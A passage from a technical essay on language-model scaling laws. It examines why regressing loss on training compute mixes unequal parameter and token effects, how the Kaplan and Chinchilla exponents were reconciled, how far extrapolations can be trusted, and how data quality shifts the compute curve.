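Both changes help in every run, and the regression finds that compute does nothing. More data wouldn't change this, since the formula already assumes perfect knowledge of the variances. The covariance has to be quite negative, as it might be if a group of developers had similar budgets and split them differently. (If the budgets were identical, X wouldn't vary and there would be no slope to fit.)

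Adding model size to the regression doesn't fix this, because the coefficient on compute becomes −0.02, the effect of tokens alone. The coefficient on model size becomes −0.10 − (−0.02) = −0.08, which is the effect of doubling the parameters and halving the tokens to keep compute fixed.

Nutrition researchers have the same difficulty with calories. Tomova, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research*, simulated people whose blood glucose rises by 5 mg/dL for every 100 kilocalories of sugar added to an otherwise unchanged diet, but by only 2 mg/dL if the sugar replaces other food. Models that hold total energy fixed are meant to estimate the smaller number. Tomova and colleagues think some of the disagreement between nutrition studies arises because researchers unknowingly estimate different effects. Compute is a simpler case because it has only two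 terms to exchange. *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data* points out that with three or more components, holding the total fixed compares one component with a mixture of all the others.

### The weights in published models

Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* gives both quantities for 27 published dense models, from Chinchilla in March 2022 to EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025. The table below applies the weight formula to these models to show how serious the problem is in practice. The last column keeps the invented effects of −0.10 and −0.02 nats per doubling, so that only the weights change the slope.

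| Dense models | Weight on parameters | Weight on tokens | Compute slope, nats per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 (16 models) | 0.52 | 0.48 | −0.062 |
| 2024–25 (11 models) | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.071 |
| All 27 | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.052 |

None of the weights is negative, but they vary a lot, and the pooled weight on parameters is lower than in either period. This is because pooling the periods adds a lot of variation, mostly in tokens. The typical model in the later period has 2.4 times as many parameters as the typical model in the earlier one, and ten times as many tokens. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the same trend for models with downloadable weights, whose ratio of training tokens to active parameters (those a token actually passes through) has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

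Removing a single model can also change the weights. Without InCoder, a small model trained on only 75 billion tokens, the 2022–23 weights change from 0.52 and 0.48 to 0.68 and 0.32. So two researchers could run the same regression on slightly different lists of models and get different compute slopes, even if parameters and tokens had the same effects in every model.

### More compute and a higher loss

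The loss law gives a more concrete case, using the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. Start with a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, and double the compute in three ways:

| Change | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.53 |
| Double the parameters | 2 billion | 20 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.45 |
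| Double the tokens | 1 billion | 40 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.45 |
| Ten times the parameters, a fifth of the tokens | 10 billion | 4 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 2.62 |

The last change is incongruent. The extra parameters lower the predicted loss by 0.197 nats and the reduction in tokens raises it by 0.285, so the loss is 0.09 higher with twice the compute. We can also split that rise as Caetano and colleagues do. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 0.077, and then trading tokens for more parameters at the new budget raises it by 0.165. If we start by doubling the tokens instead, the two steps change the loss by −0.080 and +0.168. The total is the same, but the part attributed to "the effect of more compute" depends on whether we first double the parameters or the tokens.

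The 10-billion-parameter run would have only 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the law is unreliable at that ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with ratios below 0.4, which their formula doesn't fit well. Some of those runs had losses up to 70 per cent higher than runs of similar compute, so the real loss of the 10-billion-parameter model would probably be above 2.62.

Nobody would choose that model on purpose, but milder incongruent comparisons are common. For example, Chinchilla used somewhat more compute than Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters. Among the 27 dense models in Epoch AI's table, 124 of the 351 possible pairs, about a third, are incongruent. In one of these pairs, Nemotron-4 340B used more than twice the compute of Qwen2.5-72B but half as many tokens.

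An incongruent comparison can still have the right sign. For model sizes and token counts like those two, the refit predicts a loss about 0.025 nats lower for the bigger run, because the extra parameters lower the loss by 0.033 and the missing tokens raise it by less than 0.009. But 0.025 can't be called the effect of adding something, because the bigger run also uses half as much text.

Caetano and colleagues give an easy check that only needs data on the components. If the average of any component falls as the total rises, every possible set of weights includes some incongruent comparisons. The published models fail this check in at least one place, where average training tokens drop as compute rises. The four dense models that Epoch AI lists between 8 × 10²² and 2 × 10²³ FLOP average 1.95 trillion tokens, while the four between 2 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²³ FLOP average 1.24 trillion.

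### Averaging along the curve

A fitted slope would also average over scale, even if every developer used the same split. The loss law is curved, so a tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less as models grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, the refit predicts a drop of 0.24 nats for the 1-billion-parameter model above and 0.053 nats for Chinchilla, but a straight line fitted to runs at all scales gives the same slope for both.

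Caetano and colleagues show that the slope from a regression on a total is a weighted average of the differences in outcome between neighbouring levels of that total. The weights are always positive and are largest near the average level. In scaling data, the fitted slope therefore mostly describes runs in the middle of the compute range, while forecasters usually care about the top end or beyond. Fitting a curve instead of a line helps with this problem but not with incongruent comparisons, because each point on the curve is still an average over however the runs at that budget split their compute.

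### When the average is harmless

The weights don't matter if parameters and tokens have equal effects. This condition, Tsao and colleagues' proportional aggregation, roughly holds for small changes near a compute-optimal split.

Researchers who have data on the components can test whether the total alone is enough to predict the average outcome. Caetano and colleagues suggest comparing average outcomes across different component vectors with the same total, which shouldn't differ if the total is enough. Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-budget experiments are this test with compute as the total. They show that compute alone is not enough, because outcomes differ across splits of the same budget, slightly near the best split and much more far from it.

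The average is also harmless if a fixed rule links the components, because each total then has only one vector. If D grows in proportion to N, each gets a weight of one half. Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives parameters a weight of about 0.74 and tokens about 0.26. With the invented effects from before, the compute slope would be −0.060 nats per doubling under proportional growth and −0.079 under Kaplan and colleagues' rule. Each slope correctly describes what more compute does under its own rule.

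A slope fitted along one rule can't say much about other rules, however. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* shows why. Suppose every run has k tokens per parameter and the loss law's two exponents are equal. The law then reduces to

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α

and the data determine the bracket but not A or B separately. Many pairs of A and B fit equally well and give different predictions as soon as someone changes k.

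The paper measures how much this matters using about 1,900 small models of 5 to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios, all between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other used a grid of ten model sizes and twelve dataset sizes. Laws fitted to the grid predicted new runs better than laws fitted to the fixed-ratio runs in 97 per cent of 1,500 comparisons. For runs on Wikipedia text, the law from one design implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 2.3 times bigger, while the law from the other implied 4.8 times. The grid's advantage may be smaller elsewhere. On runs released by other groups, comparably sized subsets of the two kinds did about equally well when neither covered a wide enough range of ratios.

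What a forecaster needs is weaker than either condition. The slope gives the right answer for a plan if the plan divides the increase in the same proportions as the weights. If a plan puts a share d₁ of the increase in log compute into parameters and d₂ into tokens, the fitted slope misses its effect by

β₁(d₁ − w₁) + β₂(d₂ − w₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Tsao and colleagues derive a formula of this kind for instrumental variables, and the algebra is the same here. Take the pooled weights of 0.40 and 0.60, and a developer who plans to add only parameters. The regression promises 0.052 nats per doubling and the developer gets 0.10.

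Tsao and colleagues think that in their setting the data would match the plan only by an extraordinary coincidence, since a government that lengthens schooling has no reason to copy the mix of schooling that produced the data. A laboratory can make the proportions match by choosing a scaling recipe, running a sweep of small models that follows it, and then training the big model by the same recipe. Someone who takes a slope from other people's models can't do this.

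The data can contain incongruent comparisons even if every developer would scale up sensibly. For example, one laboratory might always train at 20 tokens per parameter and another at 0.4. Given more compute, each would increase both parameters and tokens. But if the first has the small budget and the second has the large one, the only comparison in the data is the incongruent one in the table above. Assigning budgets to the laboratories at random would remove this pattern, on average.

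### Would an untrained model work as a baseline?

Caetano and colleagues offer two remedies. The first, which requires data on the components, is to average over congruent comparisons only. For training runs, this means comparing two models only if the one with more compute has at least as many parameters and was trained on at least as many tokens. Researchers can do this whenever developers publish both numbers.

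The other remedy, which needs only the total, is to compare each level with zero instead of with the neighbouring level. A child who does no activities can have only one vector, (0,0,0), so the groups can be paired in only one way, and no component can fall. In the children's data, the average effect of doing any activities compared with none is −0.167.

Zero compute is odder than zero activities. Since C = 6ND is a product, it is zero whenever D is zero, whatever the model size, so an untrained model of any size qualifies. Luckily these models are all about equally bad. A language model with random starting parameters spreads its probability almost evenly over the vocabulary, and with Kaplan and colleagues' 50,257 tokens its loss is about ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats. So the baseline is well defined for loss, and for a multiple-choice benchmark too, where it is the score from random guessing.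 (The loss law itself is no use here, because its data term becomes infinite at zero tokens.)

Hardly anyone wants to know how much a run improves on an untrained model. The run with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens improves the loss by about 8.3 nats, and the lopsided run with twice the compute improves it by about 8.2. Nearly all of each improvement comes from having trained at all. Developers pay millions for differences of a few hundredths of a nat, which rounding to the nearest tenth would hide.

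A small trained model is a better baseline. The remedy works with any single baseline vector, provided no other vector is lower in any component, so the baseline need not be zero. A researcher could take one fully specified run with fewer parameters and fewer tokens than any other in the dataset, and report the average improvement over it at each compute budget. Every comparison would then be congruent. The result would still be an average over the splits that developers used at that budget, but weighted by their observed frequencies, which are never negative.

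## Does a fixed recipe give compute a single effect?

A fixed rule for dividing compute allows only one way to allocate each budget, and a controlled sweep also removes most confounding. If more compute has a single effect anywhere, it should have one in a controlled sweep that follows such a rule.

### The best split of each budget

The usual rule is to follow the compute-optimal curve:

L\*(C) = the lowest L(N, D) among all N and D with 6ND = C

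The loss law turns this into a formula. Replacing D with C/(6N) leaves model size as the only unknown:

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises, because a bigger model leaves fewer tokens in the budget. The loss is lowest where a small percentage increase in N changes the two terms by equal and opposite amounts:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Solving for N and D gives the best split:

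N\* = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D\* = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

With the constants from the 2024 refit, G is about 0.12 and the two exponents are 0.513 and 0.487. For Chinchilla's budget the formula gives 73 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens, close to what Hoffmann and colleagues used. At the best split both terms shrink with the same power of compute, so

L\*(C) = E + K/C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α+β)

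where K is a constant. Here γ is 0.178, which means that ten times more compute removes about a third of the loss above E. From Chinchilla's budget, that is 0.053 nats.

Tsao and colleagues say that every claim about a total needs to state how the components change when the total does, and the rule does this. Other rules would too. For example, a developer who wants a small model that is cheap to run might always train on 200 tokens per parameter. Under the refit, that model's loss at Chinchilla's budget would be 0.014 nats above the optimum, and ten times more compute would lower it by 0.057 nats. Each rule gives compute a single effect, and the two effects are nearly the same.

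But the curve gives the effect of compute only when the starting model is already on it, and Gopher was not. With ten times Gopher's compute, the rule gives a model with 220 billion parameters trained on 3.8 trillion tokens, and the refit predicts a loss 0.076 nats below Gopher's. More than a quarter of that gain comes from using the best split between parameters and tokens at Gopher's own budget, which needs no extra compute. The comparison is also incongruent, since the new model is smaller than Gopher.

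### A claim about larger runs

The recipe-specific effect that König and colleagues define can express all this. Let ψ be a training recipe together with a rule for splitting compute, let y be the loss, and let the treatment a be an increase in the budget from C to 10C. For the compute-optimal rule,

τ(a, y; ψ) = L\*(10C) − L\*(C)

which has one value for each starting budget, once we average over the random differences between repeated runs.

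Researchers who run a sweep mostly want this number for a budget far above any in the sweep. König and colleagues call the small runs proxies, and write the simplest assumption that would justify using them as

τ(a, y; ψ) = τ(a, y; ψ′)

where ψ′ is a scaled-down copy of the target recipe. For compute this is plainly false, because a tenfold increase does several times more for a model with 1 billion parameters than for Chinchilla. A scaling law needs only the weaker assumption that the effect shrinks along a curve, and that small runs are enough to find the curve. To say that there is a scaling law, they point out, is usually to claim external validity across scale, meaning that the result holds beyond the runs observed. Small runs can't establish this by themselves. Somebody has to train a larger model and compare.

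### Two sweeps with different answers

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that it grows as C^0.50. The 2020 exponent was 0.88 before Kaplan and colleagues corrected for an unsuitable batch size (the amount of text a model processes between adjustments).

The disagreement affected expensive training runs. Kaplan and colleagues' rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and for two years developers used most of their extra compute to train larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues' result then led developers towards smaller models trained on more text. Yet both teams had run controlled sweeps, and each had kept its recipe fixed in some sense.

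Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan and colleagues hadn't matched to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. At each of 12 budgets they found the size with the lowest loss, and then they fitted a power law to those sizes. They started from a close imitation of Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and changed it in steps:

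| Set-up | Size exponent, RefinedWeb | Size exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's budget | Loss predicted for that size (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion | 2.14 |
| Count the last layer | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion | 2.03 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion | 1.99 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion | 1.98 |
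| Tune the optimiser instead, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion | 1.97 |

The best sizes come from extrapolating the RefinedWeb fits far beyond the 12 budgets. The last column applies the 2024 refit to those sizes, but the refit isn't reliable for the first two, which would be trained on less than one token for every five parameters. Even so, the difference of 0.02 nats between the third row and the last is more than a third of the improvement that ten times the compute would bring.

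The first change is in how compute is counted. A language model's last layer turns its internal result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both model size and compute. The omission understates compute by about 10 per cent for the largest models in the study and about 90 per cent for the smallest, which changes the slope of the curve.

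Warm-up is the opening stretch of training, in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.57 billion tokens. At low budgets this was longer than the best training run would otherwise have been, so small models needed extra tokens to finish it. Beyond the warm-up, the best number of tokens grew only slowly with compute, and most of the additional compute went into model size. When Porian and colleagues set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters, the exponent for model size fell to about 0.60.

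Next they tested Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation directly. Kaplan and colleagues' schedule lowered the learning rate over 131 billion tokens, but the best runs at these budgets used no more than 10 billion, so the rate hardly fell. Matching the decline to each run's length moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. The schedule therefore explains little of the disagreement about model size, although matching it to each run does improve the loss.

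In the last step, Porian and colleagues went back to a constant learning rate and tuned it separately for each model size, along with the batch size and a setting that controls how long the optimiser averages over past steps. With Kaplan and colleagues' batches of about half a million tokens, the best small models took only a few hundred training steps. Under the tuned rules, a model ten times bigger gets a batch 4.6 times as large and a learning rate less than half as high. The tuning brought the exponent to 0.50, and the predicted model size for Chinchilla's budget to within 15 per cent of Chinchilla's actual size.

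This result may be circular, because Porian and colleagues tuned the settings for each model size at 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, and then found that the best ratio was close to 20. They think this choice had little effect, because the original settings had favoured high ratios at small scale and the tuned settings gave a similar answer on the second dataset.

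### Fixed numbers and fixed rules

"The same recipe with more compute" describes several scaling recipes, even after a researcher has settled the split between parameters and tokens. For example, a warm-up of 1.57 billion tokens takes up all of a run on 1.57 billion tokens, but about a sixth of a run on 10 billion. A researcher who lengthens the run can keep either the number of warm-up tokens or their share of the run fixed, but not both. The batch size can also either stay the same in tokens or grow with the model.

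The choice affects the loss as well as the best model size. Porian and colleagues found that shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest budgets, but by very little at the largest. In the tuned runs, the loss falls by only about 1.4 nats from the smallest budget to the largest, as compute grows about 2,000-fold. In a sweep with Kaplan and colleagues' settings, part of the fall in loss attributed to compute therefore occurs because those settings raise the loss more for small models than for large ones.

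The loss curve from the imitation of Kaplan and colleagues nearly coincides with the one from the tuned runs. Bad settings made the small models' losses too high, omitting the last layer made their compute counts too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Someone who compared only the loss curves would think that the two sweeps showed the same effect of compute, although they imply very different ways of dividing it between model size and training data.

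Porian and colleagues mention that L(N, D) would ideally mean the loss of the best possible architecture of size N, trained in the best possible way on D tokens. In practice, they use one configuration for each pair of N and D, based on tuning and earlier work. The ideal definition would leave no settings to argue about, but nobody can measure that curve, and estimates of it change when someone finds a better method. Researchers can instead measure a less ambitious curve for a stated set of rules.

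### One set of runs, two exponents

How researchers count parameters can change the fitted exponent even when the trained models are the same. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song trained five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters, and fitted the relationship between compute and the best model size in two ways. Counting all the parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' value, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74, close to Kaplan and colleagues'.

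The reason is that embeddings take up a larger share of smaller models. Pearce and Song write the total as

N = n + ωn^(1/3)

where n is the number of parameters outside the embeddings and ω is a constant, about 47,000 for Hoffmann and colleagues' models. When n is small the second term dominates, and n has to grow much faster than N. They took the 2024 refit, rewrote it in terms of n, and simulated 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range. The simulated runs gave an exponent of 0.78, although the law that produced them has an exponent of 0.51. At larger scales the difference disappears, because n and N become almost equal.

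Pearce and Song attribute most of the historical disagreement to counting. Porian and colleagues attribute a bit over a third of it to counting and split the rest between warm-up and tuning. I trust Porian and colleagues more on warm-up, because Pearce and Song didn't examine it and ran their experiments with about a thousandth of the compute. But part of the difference between the accounts comes from their starting points. Pearce and Song tried to explain the corrected exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues began with the uncorrected one. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old counting and warm-up, they got an exponent of 0.717.

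Pearce and Song also compare the effects of compute on loss. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' fits, the whole loss falls as C^−0.057, so a tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 12 per cent. In the refit of Hoffmann and colleagues' law, the exponent is −0.178 but applies only to the reducible part of the loss, the part above E, so the same increase cuts that part by 34 per cent. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan and colleagues' formula to small models simulated from the refit, they got an exponent of −0.069, not far from −0.057. The formulas differ more at large scale because, without E, the loss in Kaplan and colleagues' formula falls towards zero.

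### What the runs leave undetermined

For two years, Hoffmann and colleagues' published analyses of their own training runs conflicted. Two of their three methods led to a recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget, but Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the constants published from the third imply about 70. The numerical search had ended early, which produced those constants and also made them look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues probably had fewer than 500. The corrected fit gives 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and agrees with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later perturbed the analysis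 in several ways and found that the recommendation still held.

Fixing the mistake in the search removed that problem. A sweep can also fail to determine the best split because of which models it includes. For example, it is hard to separate A from B in the loss law using runs that all have the same number of tokens per parameter. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* measures this problem with a condition number, which compares how precisely the runs pin down the best-determined combination of A and B with how precisely they pin down the worst-determined one. The ideal value is 1, but for single-ratio sweeps with the paper's 14 model sizes and Hoffmann and colleagues' published exponents, it is between 1,000 and 10,000.

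The condition number grows as 1/(α − β)², so it is largest when the two exponents are close. The published exponents differ by about 0.06, but those in the 2024 refit differ by only 0.018, which makes 1/(α − β)² about eleven times larger. Since the refit is the better estimate, a single-ratio sweep looks even less able to recover the law than the published exponents suggest.

A good fit does not rule out this problem. In the paper's small-model experiments, the fixed-ratio design explained on average 98.5 per cent of the variation in its own training runs, against 95.3 per cent for the grid. On new runs, it explained only 83.7 per cent, against 93.2 per cent for the grid. This design covered several low ratios, so the experiment shows that a narrow range of ratios can predict new runs poorly, whereas the proof that the condition number grows concerns a single ratio.

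The paper also checks whether 24 published sweeps cover a wide enough range of tokens per parameter to separate the parameter and data terms. Eleven pass, including Hoffmann and colleagues', whose ratios run from 0.04 to 341. Thirteen fail, most by a factor of less than four, which leaves the split between parameters and data poorly determined but doesn't make the fit useless. An easy remedy is to divide the runs between two distant ratios, such as 20 and 400 tokens per parameter.

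A laboratory that trains only at the ratio it believes to be best can learn what more compute does at that ratio, because the combined term is well determined, but not whether the ratio is best. Finding the compute-optimal curve requires training models at other ratios too, including some that are not compute-optimal.

Even with a wide range of ratios, several curves may fit the same runs. *Ambiguous Fits* takes four published sets of runs, applies the standard fitting procedure to each, and searches for other constants that fit at least as well. It then extends all the fits to 300 times the largest training compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the set, the most pessimistic curve implies 14 to 146 times as much compute as the most optimistic one for the same loss.

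Some of that spread comes from imperfect searches, since the standard fits have errors 2 to 180 per cent above the lowest possible. But a better search wouldn't remove all of it. In an artificial example, two curves whose fitting errors are within 1 per cent of the minimum still differ by a factor of 75. The effect of compute has one meaning in all these cases, because the recipe and the split are fixed, but the runs don't establish how large that effect is at a much larger scale.

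The problem is milder in Porian and colleagues' loss curve. They fitted it three times, adding one more low-budget measurement each time, and the estimate of E fell from 2.01 to 1.78 and then to 1.68. At 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, where they trained one larger model as a check, the three curves agree to within a few hundredths of a nat and come close to the measured loss of 2.943. Extended to Chinchilla's budget, the curves predict losses of 2.40, 2.29 and 2.25.

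The accuracy of an extrapolation also depends on the formula fitted. *Skaling* (2026) fits the Chinchilla law and a new law to the same runs. The two have similar errors in the farthest extrapolations when fitted to a full grid of model sizes and token counts, but when they are fitted to only an L-shaped subset of the grid, the Chinchilla law's error is about six times the new law's.

### Forecasts made before the run

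The only direct test is to publish a forecast and then train the model. König and colleagues cite an early success by DeepSeek, which predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

The clearest recent test is Delphi, a set of models that an open research project trained under one scaling recipe, with budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* (2026), the documentation page for one of the models, describes the recipe and the result. Before training the largest model (25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens), the team registered a forecast of its final loss. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the training run and was accurate to within 0.2 per cent.

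Delphi's forecast is very good, although an error of 0.2 per cent could sound more impressive than it is because most of the loss is irreducible. The 2024 refit gives a rough scale for the error, though Delphi uses different data and a different tokenizer. The refit predicts that loss falls by about 0.39 nats between 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP, and 0.2 per cent of the final loss is about 0.004 nats. An error of that size is about 1 per cent of the improvement, or as much as a developer would gain from 11 per cent more compute.

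Delphi's fixed recipe is mostly a set of rules. The architecture, optimiser, tokenizer and mixture of web text, code and mathematics are the same throughout. The warm-up always takes up the first 10 per cent of the run and the final decline in learning rate the last 20 per cent, so small models aren't handicapped as they were in Kaplan and colleagues' sweep. A correction halves the learning rate for every tenfold increase in tokens. The suite also includes deliberately lopsided models, such as one with 6.7 billion parameters and only 7 billion tokens, which help to locate the best split between parameters and tokens at each budget.

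So for one recipe, one splitting rule and one outcome, more compute had an effect the team could predict. The evidence is still narrow. The largest run used about a sixth of the compute of Chinchilla, a 2022 model. The runs behind Delphi are also among the four sets in *Ambiguous Fits*, and one accurate forecast doesn't show how many equally good fits would have been wrong. Forecasting benchmark scores takes a second step, because below about 10²¹ FLOP the models score close to chance even while the probabilities they give to correct answers improve. Marin forecasts the probabilities first, then converts them to scores with a curve fitted to other developers' models, so the score forecasts also depend on other recipes.

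A later forecast shows how much the predicted loss depends on the recipe. In *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, published in May, the computer scientist Percy Liang (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters that uses 16 billion of them for each token. The training compute was again 10²³ FLOP, which by the 6ND rule is enough for about a trillion tokens, compared with 600 billion for the Delphi model. The team made a separate forecast for this design, a loss of 2.252, and the finished model's loss was lower.

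## How much does the effect of compute depend on the data?

Delphi's forecast was for models trained on one mixture of web text, code and mathematics. Developers often change their data by filtering out junk, removing duplicate pages, adjusting the share of code, and using other models to rewrite old text. The loss law measures data only by the number of tokens, so a page of spam counts as much as a textbook page of the same length. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes adding explicit parameters for data quality to the law, because a billion good tokens may improve a model far more than a billion noisy ones. How better data alters the effect of compute depends on which part of the curve it changes.

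### Shift, slope and floor

The compute-optimal curve has the form L\*(C) = E + K/C^γ. If new data changes only K, the line for the loss above E on logarithmic axes moves up or down but keeps the same slope. A change in γ alters the slope, and a change in E alters the loss that the curve approaches as compute grows.

The table starts from the 2024 refit at Chinchilla's compute budget and makes one hypothetical change at a time. The last column gives the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the new data reduces the compute needed to reach the same loss.

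| Change | Fall in loss from ten times the compute (nats) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.053 | 1 |
| Shift: K is 10 per cent lower | 0.047 | 1.8 at every budget |
| Slope: γ is 0.200 instead of 0.178, with the same loss at Chinchilla's budget | 0.058 | 0.76 at a tenth of the budget, 1.3 at ten times the budget |
| Floor: E is 0.05 nats lower | 0.053 | 9 at Chinchilla's budget, 40 at ten times the budget |

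After a shift, ten times more compute still removes about a third of the loss above E, although the reduction in nats is different. A forecaster can therefore use the same proportion for both datasets and treat switching to the better one as equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor.

A change in slope rules this out, because the proportion then differs between datasets. The curves can also cross. In the example, the new data gives a loss 0.09 nats higher than the old data at a thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. A team that tested both datasets only at that scale would reject the one that is better for large models.

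Lowering the loss floor, E, doesn't change the effect of compute in nats, because E cancels when we subtract one loss from another. But no fixed multiple of compute can replace the better data. If a model trained on the better data used more than about 600 times Chinchilla's budget, no amount of compute could bring a model trained on the old data down to the same loss.

### Theories of the slope

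Many theorists think the slope comes from the text. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) describes one such theory, the quantization model, which treats knowledge as a list of separate skills. The k-th most common skill comes up with frequency proportional to k^(−a). A model with room for N skills learns the N most common ones, and every skill it lacks adds the same error whenever it comes up. Adding up the frequencies of the missing skills gives a loss proportional to N^(−(a−1)). If rare skills make up more of the text, a is smaller and the loss falls more slowly.

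*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models limited by data. Its theory predicts the scaling exponent from measurable statistics of the text, so the exponent should vary between datasets. On any one dataset, a broad class of architectures should share the same exponent and differ only in the constant factor.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue the opposite: the exponents are fixed, and the text changes mainly the coefficients. They trace the loss to three sources:

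- Training time. The function that turns a model's scores into probabilities makes learning slow down as the model becomes confident, so this part of the loss falls as the cube root of training time.
- Width. A model stores more features than it has dimensions, and the resulting interference falls in inverse proportion to the width m.
- Depth. Layers average out one another's errors, so this part falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers ℓ.

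A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3). The loss exponents for parameters and tokens are then both 1/3, and when compute C is split optimally between the two, the loss above its floor falls as C^(−1/6).

The 2024 refit's exponents for parameters, tokens and compute are 0.348, 0.366 and 0.178, all close to these predictions. Liu and Gore's formula also fits the losses of two other model families, Pythia and Farseer. But in their main fits they set the exponents in advance and estimated only the coefficients, so a good fit doesn't show that other exponents would fit worse. They also used existing model families instead of training one design on several texts, which would be the direct test. They present the idea as a hypothesis that still needs checking.

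Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Universal scaling law* that researchers have found scaling laws across data of many qualities and mixtures. This shows that the form of the curve is stable, but the exponent can still vary, so it doesn't settle how much the effect of compute depends on the data. The paper's own fit, to a family of mixture-of-experts models, has a compute exponent of 0.091, about half that of the refit.

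### Twenty-three datasets from one web crawl

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the effect of compute depends on the data in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*. They made 23 datasets from the same web crawl and trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. For 14 of the datasets, they filtered the pages, for instance by removing offensive text or near-duplicates. The other nine contain text that a language model had rewritten as encyclopaedia-style articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters, alone or mixed with the original pages. They kept the architecture, optimiser, learning rate and batch size the same throughout and evaluated every model on the same texts.

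They found that the data changes both the coefficients and the exponents. Their fitted constants for parameters and tokens imply these compute exponents for the question-and-answer datasets:

| Training text | Compute exponent γ | Share of loss above the floor removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 0.174 | 33% |
| One-third rewritten | 0.186 | 35% |
| Two-thirds rewritten | 0.198 | 37% |
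| All rewritten | 0.180 | 34% |

So the slopes differ, but not by much. The fitted floors are also close together, between 1.41 and 1.53 nats.

For five of the filtered datasets, Ardalani and colleagues report quite different fits, with compute exponents of 0.10 to 0.13 and floors of only 0.05 to 0.50 nats. A floor of 0.05 is not believable, because it would mean that a perfect model could guess nearly every next token of ordinary text. If a fitted floor is too low, more of the loss counts as reducible. The reducible loss then seems to fall proportionally more slowly, so the exponent is too low as well. Kaplan and colleagues' formula, which has no floor, has the same problem.

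Ardalani and colleagues examine this problem in an appendix. Across 299 pairs of training and test texts, the standard fit put the floor below 0.1 nats in 59 per cent of cases. In one example where training and test text came from the same source, the floor became measurable only once the fit included models of about 2 billion parameters and runs of about 5 billion tokens. They then refitted the curves with a penalty that pulls the floor towards a theoretical value. In theory, the floor is the entropy of the test text (its inherent unpredictability) plus a term for how much the training text differs from it, so filtering the training text can change the floor even when the test text stays the same.

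The penalty cut the share of implausible floors to 3 per cent, and the differences between filters remained. But the theoretical value includes a constant chosen to match the losses that real models reach, so part of the improvement comes from that choice. The data therefore probably changes the slope, but by an uncertain amount.

Their batch size adds to the uncertainty. Every run used batches of a million tokens, so the shortest runs, on 100 million tokens, took only about 100 steps. Porian and colleagues found that large batches raise the loss of small runs in particular. This may have affected every exponent, but it can't easily explain the differences between datasets, since the settings were the same for all of them.

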